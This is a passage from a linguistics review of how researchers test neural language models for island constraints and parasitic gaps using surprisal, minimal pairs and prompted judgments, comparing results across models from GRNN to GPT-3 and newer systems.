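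This is the same reasoning as in the experiments with human raters, with one more subtraction to measure how much the filler changes the model's prediction. Experiments with raters don't need that step because raters judge the whole sentence. A small interaction inside an island is weak evidence that the model has learned the constraint unless the control shows a large one, because a model that had learned nothing about fillers would score near zero in both. The control also needs about the same distance between filler and gap. Otherwise, a model would seem to have learned an island even if the filler's effect on its predictions simply faded over several words.

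Using this method, Wilcox and colleagues found weaker expectations inside most of the islands they tested, including wh-islands. Researchers disagree about whether a weakened expectation, such as the 1 bit left over in the invented example, is enough, or whether the model must give the grammatical continuation a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

### Choices that change the result

Some researchers add up surprisal over the whole sentence instead of measuring it at a critical point. In 2018 Chowdhury and Zamparelli found that a neural network gave low probabilities to island violations, but also to yes-or-no questions, which contain no filler and so cannot violate an island. They concluded that the network was responding to complexity and position rather than to islands. Wilcox and colleagues considered this too hasty, because the network might have learned islands correctly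 but learned something wrong about yes-or-no questions. Total surprisal for the sentence cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The choice matters most when a test has only two sentences. "That" is more common than "what" after "We know", so a total includes a difference unrelated to the gap. In a full set of four, this difference occurs once with a gap and once with an object, so it cancels out. Totals still include irrelevant variation from later words. But measuring only "the gazelle" can miss a real effect, because a sentence with a filler and no gap isn't definitely ungrammatical until it ends.

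Researchers must also decide whether to count correct choices or measure the size of the difference. Accuracy is easy to compare between tests, but it counts a model as correct even if it assigns 0.5001 to the good continuation and 0.4999 to the bad one. Wilcox and colleagues prefer differences in bits, which would show that such a model barely distinguishes the two. However, bits have no fixed conversion to human ratings, so an island effect of 6 bits can't be called larger or smaller than a human effect of 1.15 on the z-score scale. Researchers can still compare relative sizes, such as the effect for "which car" against the effect for "what".

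The last choice is whether to test a base model or a chat model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in text. Companies turn it into a chat model by training it further on instructions and preferred answers, which changes the probabilities it assigns. White and Arase compared three base models with their chat-tuned versions, using two methods. The first compares sentence probabilities. The second asks the model whether a sentence is acceptable and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The figures are percentages of pairs correct, averaged over the three levels of word frequency.

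| Model | Sentence probability, base | Sentence probability, chat-tuned | Yes or no, base | Yes or no, chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4 | 58.9 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 75.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |

Chat training barely changed the probability scores of Llama and Qwen, but it brought Gemma's close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma evidently still knew the grammar, since the chat version did best of all when asked directly. Its probabilities for bare sentences may reflect what a chat assistant is likely to write. A poor probability score from a chat model is therefore weak evidence that the model has not learned a constraint, and base models are the safer choice for the four-sentence test.

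### Asking for a judgment

In the first careful comparisons, asking a model for a yes-or-no judgment of whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists ask speakers, worked less well than measuring probabilities. The models used are now several generations old. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. For grammar, they used pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "*Every child have studied". They compared the probabilities of the two sentences directly and also tried three ways of asking the model about them. The direct comparison nearly always gave the best results. Models that did better than guessing did better when the question showed both sentences than when it showed one.

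Hu and Levy argue that asking a model whether a sentence is good tests more than grammar. The model also has to interpret the question, including the phrase "a good sentence of English", and give its answer in the right form. A failure at either step could produce a wrong answer, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

The same issue caused a dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked several OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. They concluded that the models tended to answer "yes" and failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, gave each sentence a matched partner and compared the probabilities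 the models assigned to the two. By this measure, the models scored at or near the maximum on every construction except centre embedding, the pattern in "The dog the rat the cat ate scared ran". People had judged only 47.1% of those sentences correctly. Across all items, people were more likely to accept a sentence if it had a low surprisal relative to its partner, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 in two of the models.

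Hu and colleagues also repeated the original question in the form that the human participants had seen, which asked for one of two letters instead of an open answer. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models they tried, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. This rebuts the claim that the models could not do the task, but it doesn't support prompting as a method, because a single wording is not a reliable test if a small change to the question can remove a bias.

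Leivada and colleagues replied that the comparison was unfair, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one to compare it with, and a model that can't do this differs from them in an important way. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, added that assigning probabilities is not a language task, because researchers have to interpret the numbers to learn anything about language from them. They asked the chatbots Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 to judge 40 sentences ten times each, which gave 1,200 judgments. ChatGPT-4 was right 80% of the time and people 76%, but its advantage came entirely from the grammatical sentences. It also changed its answer to a repeated question more often than people did, in 12.5% of cases against 9.6%.

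Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that any model that accurately reflects what people say will give some ungrammatical strings a higher probability than some grammatical ones. No probability threshold can therefore separate the two, but this does not show that the model has no grammar. It also leaves open whether the model has anything like a speaker's ability to judge a single sentence. Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models do not distinguish likelihood from grammaticality at all.

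Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found evidence against Katzir's view in six base models. They trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, using only the model's internal activity at the end of each sentence. The classifier did better than probability on standard tests of English grammar, including tests that don't compare sentences in pairs. It did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as a measure of grammar should. But on Dutch minimal pairs, probability was more accurate in all four models they tested. The models' internal activity seems to contain some information about grammaticality that their probabilities obscure, although the classifier's success doesn't show that the models use this information.

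### Newer models and hidden probabilities

Larger models have narrowed the gap and sometimes reversed it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared the two methods in 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using about a thousand minimal pairs and eight questions. Probabilities gave better results than questions in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but worse results in models of that size or larger.

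Even so, the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with agreement of only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. This does not prove that none exists, but it means researchers cannot treat a model's answers as a report of its probabilities.

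Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found some larger advantages for asking models questions, in tests of 17 recent chat-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The tests concerned which word an answer should emphasize. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Probabilities gave better results than guessing in every model and worked best in the small ones. In several larger models, however, asking which sentence was better gave much higher scores, up to 95.3% in Gemma 4 31B.

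Pasternak attributes this to style. Chat models seldom write words in capitals or bold type without a reason, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between them is less reliable. When random strings of symbols replaced the usual marks of emphasis, probability scores fell more than scores on the two-sentence questions, as this explanation predicts. But chat training may also be part of the cause. Pasternak tested no base models, and the advantage of questions over probability scores was largest in the Gemma 4 family. White and Arase found that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B did badly on sentence probability even with ordinary sentences without emphasis marks.

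For islands, higher scores on direct questions are not necessarily better evidence. Pasternak considers whether a model's explicit judgments draw on factual knowledge, like knowing a recipe, but thinks they may equally reflect how the model interprets its input. Factual knowledge is a particular risk with islands because linguistics textbooks contain many island violations marked with asterisks. A model could repeat what linguists have written about "whether" clauses even if its own predictions don't follow the constraint. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Explain-then-Process* (2025) that models could often explain a grammatical rule and still fail to apply it to a sentence. Adding the explanation to the question improved their judgments. Questions are clearly useful for ambiguous sentences, because a sentence with two readings has only one probability. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation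 Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) therefore uses prompts to find out whom models take an ambiguous "he" to refer to.

Researchers often have no choice of method. The four-sentence test requires the probability of a word that the researcher has chosen, such as "yesterday", even when the model would have written something else. OpenAI stopped providing such probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models in 2023. By 2025, according to Song and colleagues, most commercial models did not give access to the numbers used to calculate them. Tests based on surprisal therefore mostly use models whose weights anyone can download. For most closed models, the evidence about islands has to come from the models' answers to questions, and it is uncertain what those answers measure.

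## Testing models on wh-islands

The fullest test of wh-islands in language models is Wilcox and colleagues' paper in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They applied the four-sentence design to five models, including GPT-3, for which OpenAI still supplied word probabilities.

| Model | Type | Training text | Amount | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | counts of word sequences | British National Corpus | about 100 million words | 9 years |
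| GRNN | recurrent network | English Wikipedia | 90 million tokens | 8 years |
| JRNN | recurrent network | news reports | about 1 billion words | 80 years |
| GPT-2 | Transformer | internet text | about 8 billion tokens | 10 lifetimes |
| GPT-3 | Transformer | mostly internet text | about 114 billion words | 100 lifetimes |

The last column is based on the assumption that a person hears about 11 million words a year. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, while a Transformer can use every earlier token directly. The 5-gram model, included as a baseline, predicts each word from the four words before it.

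The wh-island items compare an ordinary embedded clause with one that begins with "whether":

- I know who Alex said your friend insulted _ yesterday.
- *I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted _ yesterday.

Each sentence belongs to a full set of four. In all four neural networks, "who" changed the surprisal of the measured words less after "whether" than in the control. If "whether" made no difference, a reduction this large would turn up in fewer than one experiment in a thousand (p < 0.001). The 5-gram model showed no reduction and could not have shown one, because it predicts "yesterday" from only the four preceding words, "whether your friend insulted", so "who" cannot affect the surprisal.

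### Does "whether" block only the filler?

A network might show a smaller wh-effect simply because it loses track of earlier words in a difficult sentence. Wilcox and colleagues ran several experiments to test this. They began by asking whether the networks link a filler to any later gap or only to one in the right part of the sentence, using 45 sets of sentences like these:

- The fact that the reporter knows who the witness surprised _ annoyed the jury.
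- *The fact that the reporter knows who the witness shocked the jury surprised _ during the trial.

In the second sentence, the gap comes after the embedded question has ended, where "who" cannot fill it. The wh-effect shrank or reversed in all four networks. But the gap is also further from the filler, so distance alone might explain the result.

To separate the two, the researchers moved the gap further away without making the sentence ungrammatical, as in "I know who the guard said the cook thought the footman believed the countess offended _". All four networks kept a significant wh-effect with up to five layers of clauses, although it weakened with depth. Over long distances, the effect was stronger in these grammatical sentences than in the ungrammatical ones for GRNN, JRNN and GPT-2. It was not significantly stronger for GPT-3, so distance remains a possible explanation for that model.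 Distance matters less for wh-islands, where the ungrammatical sentence is only one word longer than its control.

A more serious worry, as *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) explains, is that a network might lower its expectation of a gap in any sufficiently complex structure. Wilcox and colleagues therefore tested whether other information could pass through the same structures. "The actress said they insulted" makes "her" more likely than "his" as the next word. If "whether" blocked everything before it, this preference should weaken in "The actress said whether they insulted". They found no difference in the preference between the two sentences in any of the networks, although "whether" did reduce the influence of "who".

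This control rules out a complete loss of information, but the two tasks are not equally hard. A network can favour "her" using only the gender of a noun it has seen, but to predict a gap it must also track whether it has already assigned the filler to one. Both "his" and "her" are grammatical, because the pronoun can refer to someone outside the sentence, so the preference reflects likelihood rather than grammar.

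A more direct test is whether the filler regains its influence after the island ends. In "I know who the man that bought the painting insulted _", the model has to retain the filler "who" across a relative clause. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports such a test on relative clauses and clauses of time. In JRNN, removing the filler added only about one bit of surprisal at a gap inside the island, but between two and five bits at a permitted gap after it, so JRNN had evidently retained the filler. The evidence from filled objects was weaker, because the filler's effect on them mostly did not return. An equivalent test for wh-islands could use "I know who the question of whether your friend had left annoyed _", but these experiments did not include "whether" clauses.

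### The other six islands

Wilcox and colleagues tested the four networks on seven types of island and found a significant island effect in 24 of the 28 tests. These effects ranged from 2.6 to 9.3 bits and were largest for coordination, adjuncts and complex noun phrases. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) points out that some gaps in a coordinated verb phrase are acceptable, so coordination is less uniform than the test items suggest. Wilcox and colleagues also built pronoun controls for the islands where they could, and none of those islands weakened the preference for "his" or "her".

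The four failures involved three types of island:

- GPT-2 showed no significant effect for left-branch islands, which prevent "how expensive" from leaving the rest of its noun phrase behind, as in "*I know how expensive you bought _ a car".
- GRNN and GPT-2 showed none for clauses that serve as subjects, as in "*I know who for the seniors to defeat _ will be trivial".
- GRNN showed none for a gap in a phrase attached to the subject, as in "*I know who the painting by _ fetched a high price".

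GRNN's failure on the last type provides little evidence about islands, because its wh-effect was weak even in the control sentences. The subject clauses may also have been a poor test. The researchers used "for … to" clauses to avoid two adjacent instances of "that" in the sentences without a filler, but they suspect that speakers find a gap in these clauses less objectionable than one in a "that" clause.

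Size did not explain which models passed. JRNN passed all seven tests after training on about a hundredth as much text as GPT-3, while GPT-2 failed two of them. Even GRNN, trained on about as many words as an eight-year-old has heard, succeeded on wh-islands.

### An earlier test with a better control

GRNN's success on wh-islands looks less secure beside an earlier experiment. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler–Gap Dependencies?*, tested GRNN and JRNN on 24 items with three kinds of embedded clause:

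- I know what Alex said your friend devoured _ at the party.
- I know what Alex said that your friend devoured _ at the party.
- *I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured _ at the party.

In JRNN, the link between filler and gap was about as strong with "that" as without it, and significantly weaker with "whether". In GRNN, "whether" weakened the link compared with the bare clause, but the difference between "whether" and "that" just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.071 for the words after the gap and 0.052 for the whole clause). Over the whole clause, "that" also weakened the link. The researchers concluded that GRNN treated a "that" clause as roughly half an island, and they listed wh-islands among its failures.

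The later experiment compares "whether" only with the bare clause, so GRNN's success could come partly from having any word introduce the clause. The two studies also measured surprisal at different points when an object was present, so part of the change may come from the method. JRNN passed the stricter comparison in 2018, but the later paper does not include that comparison for GPT-2 or GPT-3.

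Subject islands have the same problem. In 2018 the researchers compared a gap in "the painting by _" as a subject with the same gap in an object, where it is acceptable. Neither network showed the right contrast. GRNN treated the phrase as an island in both positions, and JRNN treated it as an island in neither. The later control sentence, "I know what fetched a high price", contains no such phrase, so a network could pass by treating every phrase like "the painting by _" as an island, in either subject or object position.

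### Is "said whether" natural?

English speakers use "say whether" mostly in questions and negative sentences, as in "Alex didn't say whether your friend had left". "Alex said whether your friend insulted the guest" sounds odd even though it contains no gap. The advantage of "said" is that it can also introduce an ordinary clause, so the control and the island can share a verb. *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?* (Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin, 2022) used the more natural "wondered if", but its control then needed a different verb, as in "I think that you met".

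The oddness of "said whether" should not by itself produce an island effect, because it is present with both "who" and "that" and so cancels out. It could still matter if it made the network's later predictions vaguer, which would shrink every difference. The pronoun control is evidence against this, since it also used "said whether" and the preference for "her" remained.

Items with "what" raise another difficulty. "I know what Alex said" can be a complete sentence, with the gap directly after "said", and "whether" could then begin an afterthought, as in "I know what Alex said, whether your friend likes it or not". If a network parsed the sentence this way, "what" would not lead it to predict another gap, and the wh-effect would shrink even without an island constraint. Wilcox and colleagues had themselves shown in 2018 that GRNN and JRNN predict a gap much less strongly once the filler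 already has one. A verb such as "wonder", which takes "what" as its object less often, would make this reading less likely.

### What complexity alone can produce

An experiment on other islands shows that complexity can produce effects very similar to those of a constraint. Chowdhury and Zamparelli (2018), in *RNN Simulations of Grammaticality Judgments on Long-distance Dependencies*, trained a recurrent network on about 136 million words, mostly from Wikipedia, and tested it on subjects and relative clauses. They summed surprisal over the whole sentence, using natural logarithms rather than bits. Each question with a filler had a yes-or-no counterpart, such as "Did John see the person that dated Mary?", and a matching statement, neither of which can violate an island.

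| Question with a filler | Filler | Yes-or-no | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has Tim seen a portrait of _? | 51.26 | 45.81 | 36.40 |
| *Who has a portrait of _ scared Tim? | 54.32 | 51.05 | 41.73 |
| *Who has Tim seen a portrait that showed _? | 59.11 | 54.35 | 43.95 |
| *Who has a portrait that showed _ scared Tim? | 60.76 | 58.54 | 50.57 |

The subtraction used in experiments with people shows no sign of an island effect here. In the first column, the acceptable question has the lowest surprisal and the question that violates two constraints has the highest, as expected if the model had learned the constraints, but surprisal rises in almost the same way in the other columns. Replacing "a portrait of" with a relative clause in object position adds 7.85 in questions with a filler, 8.54 in yes-or-no questions and 7.55 in statements. Moving "a portrait of" from object to subject adds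 3.06 with a filler and more than 5 without one.

Chowdhury and Zamparelli attributed both increases to complexity and position, since a complex phrase at the start of a sentence can disturb all the predictions that follow. They tested this with long phrases that contain no clause, such as "the publisher, the journalist and their families". Sentences averaged 73.01 when such a phrase was the subject and 66.64 when it was the object.

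These results are a good reason to distrust any island test that lacks sentences without a filler. They are weaker evidence against the wh-island result, because Chowdhury and Zamparelli did not test wh-islands and used totals for the whole sentence, whereas the wh-effect cancels out the complexity of the embedded clause. In the 2018 experiment, the "that" and "whether" clauses were about equally complex, and JRNN still distinguished them.

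### What rarity alone can produce

Writers hardly ever link a filler to a gap inside a "whether" clause. A network could learn this as a fact about "whether" and assign gaps there a lower probability, with no general knowledge of islands. Wilcox and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing gaps under many layers of clauses, which are also very rare. In a collection of about 100,000 sentences from conversations with children, only nine had four layers of embedding. The networks still predicted gaps at that depth, so they don't rule out a gap just because such gaps are rare.

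However, a rare sentence can be made of common steps. Lisa Pearl and Jon Sprouse built a learner on this idea in 2013. For each gap, it lists the phrases that contain the gap, from the outermost in, and multiplies the probabilities of every three consecutive phrases. A gap four clauses down can score reasonably well because "said" and "thought" clauses often lead to gaps. A gap inside an island scores poorly because its list includes a sequence of three phrases that the learner has almost never encountered. After training on speech to children, the learner broadly matched adult judgments, although it needed the structure of each sentence as input. The neural networks could be doing something similar without being given the structure, which would explain both their tolerance of deeply embedded gaps and their response to "whether".

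If the networks instead learned one constraint on all filler-gap dependencies, it should apply in every construction that has a filler. Cartner and colleagues found that people show subject-island effects of nearly the same size in three constructions. Ozaki and colleagues tested GRNN and JRNN on five constructions, including clefts ("It was Alex that you met _"), comparatives, topicalization and "tough" sentences ("Thomas was difficult to persuade _"). They combined "wondered if" islands with complex noun phrases, so their results do not isolate wh-islands.

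Islands raised the surprisal of sentences with a filler and a gap on every measure in embedded questions, and on most measures in clefts and comparatives. In "tough" sentences they lowered surprisal at the gap, the opposite of what a constraint predicts. They had no effect in topicalization. Neither network had learned that topicalization needs a gap, so there was no expectation of one for an island to reduce. The networks generally did better on constructions that are more common in the *Wall Street Journal* (correlations between 0.65 and 0.86 in strength, depending on the network and the measure), but with only five constructions this is suggestive at most.

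Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested whether GRNN has a shared representation of filler-gap constructions. They gave it extra training on clefts, or on topicalization, and then tested it on the other constructions. If the representation were shared, training on one construction should improve performance on the others, but they concluded that the network relied on superficial properties of each construction. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes the results of such retraining experiments as mixed and cautions that surprisal may not directly reflect a model's internal representations. For GRNN at least, the evidence favours separate learning of each construction over a single constraint.

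### How much must the expectation fall?

Howitt and colleagues distinguish a weak standard, which requires only that the wh-effect be smaller inside an island than outside it, from a strict one, which requires that the effect inside be indistinguishable from zero. The 24 successes of Wilcox and colleagues meet the weak standard. A network can meet the weak standard even if "who" still makes a gap more likely inside the "whether" clause. For example, if the wh-effect at the gap falls from 5 bits to 1, the filler still doubles the probability of a gap in the island. That ratio does not give the probability itself, so a reduced wh-effect does not show that the network would avoid writing the bad sentence or rank it below a good one.

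A model can pass the strict standard more easily in a small or noisy experiment than in a precise one, because the margin of error is more likely to include zero. People may also fail to meet this standard. Wilcox and colleagues accepted a reduction in 2018 because readers' expectation of a gap weakens inside islands but does not always disappear. In ratings, however, people show robust island effects. *Reassessing L2 sensitivity to island constraints* (2025) again found them for wh-islands and "whether" clauses in native English speakers.

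Ozaki and colleagues proposed two further requirements for the basic dependency. Surprisal must "flip", so that a filler lowers it at a gap and raises it at a filled object, and it must "divide", so that grammatical versions of a sentence have lower surprisal than ungrammatical ones. For ordinary embedded questions, both networks showed the flip at the critical words, which means they had learned the link between filler and gap in both directions, but they showed division less consistently. Lan, Chemla and Katzir have since applied a demanding test of this kind to sentences in which a second gap makes the first acceptable.

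Tests of newer models mostly use simpler comparisons. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of sentences such as "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "*What did the girl see whether he likes?" GPT-5.4 was right on more than 90% of the wh-island pairs. GPT-2 was right on 95.1% of all island pairs, which also covered complex noun phrases and adjuncts. But 5-gram models, which cannot connect "what" with a gap so far away, scored between 56% and 72% on the same three types, significantly better than guessing. Some of the pairs must therefore contain local clues, such as the relative frequency of "see that" and "see whether". Adding the same pairs without a filler, such as "Did the girl see that he likes it?" and "Did the girl see whether he likes it?", would show how much of GPT-5.4's success depends on "what".

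## Testing harder gap patterns

A model could pass the wh-island tests by learning a simple rule: expect a gap after a filler, except inside certain clauses. This rule gives the wrong answer when a second gap rescues an island violation:

- *I know who John's talking to _ is going to annoy you soon.
- I know who John's talking to _ is going to annoy _ soon.

In both sentences, "John's talking to _" is the subject of "is going to annoy", just as "John's behaviour" could be. Subjects are islands, so the gap after "to" makes the sentence with "you" unacceptable. When the object of "annoy" is missing too, the sentence becomes acceptable and means that John's talking to a certain person is going to annoy that same person. The gap inside the subject is called a parasitic gap because it depends on the gap after "annoy".

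Across-the-board movement has a similar effect in coordinations:

- *I know who John met _ recently and is going to annoy you soon.
- I know who John met _ recently and is going to annoy _ soon.

These patterns are stricter tests because a learner must know both that the island blocks a gap and that a second gap can make the first acceptable. A second gap doesn't rescue every violation. For example, "*I know who the question whether _ jumped surprised _ yesterday" is still unacceptable.

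Wilcox and colleagues found that GRNN and JRNN predict only one gap per filler. This is correct for most English sentences, but it puts a model at a particular disadvantage when a second gap follows. After "who John's talking to _", such a model favours an object after "annoy", where a speaker would leave a gap.

### Preferring the ungrammatical word

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, used both patterns to challenge the conclusion that networks learn fillers and gaps adequately from text. They tested seven models: two trained on 8.6 million tokens of speech to children, two trained on English Wikipedia (including the recurrent network GRNN), GPT-2, GPT-3, and GPT-J, an open model trained on about 402 billion tokens.

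Templates with varied names, verbs and adverbs produced 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. The two sentences in each pair are identical through "annoy". The next word is either "soon", which shows a gap, or an object such as "you". A model passed if it gave "soon" a higher probability than the object, by any margin.

GPT-3 passed on 40.9% of the parasitic-gap pairs and 71.6% of the across-the-board pairs. Among the other six models, GRNN scored highest on parasitic gaps, at 18.1%, and a Transformer trained on speech to children scored highest on across-the-board movement, at 30.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so these six models usually preferred the ungrammatical word.

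A model trained on 8.6 million tokens did better on across-the-board movement than GPT-J, which was trained on over 40,000 times as much text. That ranking would be surprising if the score measured only grammar. A model could also prefer "you" to "soon" simply because "you" is far more common. All seven models preferred the gap in the simple sentence "I know who you talked with _ yesterday", but the alternative there was "Mary", a much rarer word than "you", so this result doesn't show that they could overcome a preference for "you".

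### Absolute and relative preference

To remove such local preferences, Lan and colleagues added two sentences without a filler to each set:

- *I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy soon.
- I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon.

They define the preference for a gap as

D = S("you") − S("soon")

where S is surprisal. The absolute test requires D to be above zero after a filler. The relative test, a difference-in-differences, requires only that D be higher with a filler than without one. Invented numbers show how far apart the two tests can be.

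| Context | Surprisal of "soon" (gap) | Surprisal of "you" (object) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| with "who" | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| with "that" | 15 | 5 | −10 |

The relative score is −6 − (−10) = 4 bits, so the model passes. The filler "who" shifts the model's predictions toward the grammatical "soon", but even after "who" the model gives the ungrammatical "you" 2⁶, or 64, times the probability of "soon".

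On the relative test, only GPT-3 and GPT-J had convincingly high scores. GPT-2 stayed below 80% on both patterns, and the smaller models did much worse. The Transformer trained on Wikipedia scored 14.4% on parasitic gaps, so in most sets its preference for a gap was weaker with the filler than without it. The frequency of "you" cannot explain this result, because it affects both contexts.

A high relative score, however, proves little. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get one by treating "who" as a signal that "soon" is likely and "you" unlikely anywhere later in the sentence. That model would have learned nothing about islands or about what makes a gap inside one acceptable.

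### Adding the missing examples

The scores may be low because the training text contains too little evidence about double gaps, or because the networks are too weak to use the evidence that is there. Lan and colleagues tried to find out which explanation was right by retraining the Wikipedia Transformer with 200 extra sentences for each pattern. Half of the 200 had a filler and two gaps, and half had no filler and no gaps. The added sentences were simpler than the test items. For example, the model saw "I know who John's attitude towards _ upset _ yesterday" in training and "I know who John's talking to _ is about to bother _ soon" in the test.

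| Pattern and test | Original text | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, absolute | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, relative | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, absolute | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, relative | 56.7% | 97.2% |

The relative scores rose sharply, so the network could make some use of the richer text. Lan and colleagues took this as support for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They reasoned that the network's earlier failure was at least partly due to its original training text, so children who learn these patterns from similar input must have some bias of their own.

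They call this support tentative, with good reason. The original text might contain indirect evidence that only a better learner than this network could use. Nobody knows what biases the network itself has. The result also comes from a single training run, so another random starting point might give different figures.

The absolute scores weaken the argument further. Retraining made the network more sensitive to the filler, but it still gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability in almost 95% of the parasitic-gap pairs. The across-the-board result is more persuasive, although the network was also wrong in nearly two-thirds of those pairs.

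### A dispute about the test

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, replied that the choice of score had made GPT-2 look worse than it is. In one example from the original materials, "I know who Bob's talking to _ is about to bother", the object "you" had a surprisal of 4.14 bits, while "soon", which signals a gap, had 22.98. Without the filler, the figures were 5.77 and 23.34. Across all the parasitic-gap items, the words that signalled a gap averaged about 11.5 bits more surprisal than the objects, which makes them roughly 3,000 times less probable, so a filler would need a very large effect to make them the more probable continuation.

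This objection to the absolute test is sound, but GPT-2 also fails the relative test on the example, by 1.27 bits. D is −18.84 with the filler and −17.57 without it.

Pistotti and colleagues recommend measuring wh-effects instead. They wrote new items with Gemini 2.5, checked them by hand and kept 33 sets. Each set covers every combination of filler, subject gap and object gap. GPT-2's average wh-effects all had the expected sign:

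| Continuation after "who" or "that" | wh-effect in bits |
|---|---|
| the story about _ is likely to damage _ severely | −2.61 |
| the story about the politician is likely to damage _ severely | −3.50 |
| the story about _ is likely to damage the campaign severely | +1.32 |
| the story about the politician is likely to damage the campaign severely | +4.22 |

The filler made a gap after "damage" less surprising and an object there more surprising, whether or not the subject contained a gap. Pistotti and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of fillers and gaps, even in sentences with parasitic gaps.

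However, the wh-effect is not a stricter standard than the relative test. When only the filler changes, the relative score just combines the two wh-effects. In the invented example above, the wh-effects are 12 − 15 = −3 at the gap and 6 − 5 = +1 at the object. Both have the right sign, although the model strongly prefers the ungrammatical word. GPT-2 passed the relative test on 87.9% of the 33 new items but the absolute test on only 51.5%. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a model must prefer the grammatical word than about whether to use wh-effects or difference-in-differences.

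The four wh-effects also don't establish that GPT-2 has learned what is special about parasitic gaps. A model that assigned more probability to gaps and less to objects after any filler would produce the same four signs. The effect sizes even suggest that GPT-2's predictions partly follow a pattern of one gap per filler. The filler shifts the preference for a gap after "damage" by 4.22 + 3.50 = 7.72 bits when the subject has no gap, and by about half as much, 1.32 + 2.61 = 3.93 bits, when it has one. This comparison is imperfect, because "that the story about _ is likely" is already ungrammatical before "damage", and GPT-2's predictions after such a string are hard to interpret.

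*Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* pointed out in 2019 that a single combined score hides which half of the dependency a model has learned. Separate wh-effects avoid this problem. They also avoid a flaw in the original sets, where the sentences without a filler also had no gap in the subject. Because both the filler and the subject gap changed, the relative score did not isolate the effect of the filler.

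### How much depends on the sentences

In a companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), the same researchers also blamed the wording of the original items. Because "John's" can stand for "John is", the supposedly ungrammatical sentence "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" can be read, though awkwardly, as "I know that who John is talking to is going to annoy you soon".

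This ambiguity explains very little of the failure. The researchers removed all the items of this kind, which left 5,760 sets:

| GPT-2 on parasitic gaps | Absolute test | Relative test |
|---|---|---|
| original 8,064 sets | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| 5,760 sets without the ambiguity | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| 10 newly written sets | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 33 newly written sets | 51.5% | 87.9% |

The large improvement came only with the new sentences. These have simpler subjects than the old ones, such as "the story about _" instead of "Bob's decision to dance with _", and they replace very common objects such as "you" with less predictable ones. In the ten new sets the object is a name such as "Anna". In the 33 sets it can be a phrase such as "the campaign", whose surprisal is summed over two words, while only a single adverb follows the gap. A less common or longer object has a higher surprisal, which raises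 the absolute score even if the model handles gaps no better.

The new scores therefore show that the 5.6% figure depends as much on the words "you" and "soon" as on parasitic gaps, but they don't show that GPT-2 had learned the pattern all along. A better control would use the same two words in a simple sentence, such as "I know who John is going to annoy _ soon" and "*I know who John is going to annoy you soon". If a model chose correctly there and wrongly after a parasitic gap, word frequency could not fully explain the error.

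Human ratings would also help, since Lan and colleagues relied on contrasts that linguists regard as clear. *Causal Drawbridges* uses human ratings of 46 coordinated verb phrases. Among the examples with a gap in only one part, many of the better-rated ones began with a verb that needs no object. The across-the-board test uses verbs that take objects, such as "met" and "saw", so its violations are probably among the clearer ones. But a test with only two categories cannot show whether a model matches people's finer distinctions.

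### Carrying knowledge from one construction to another

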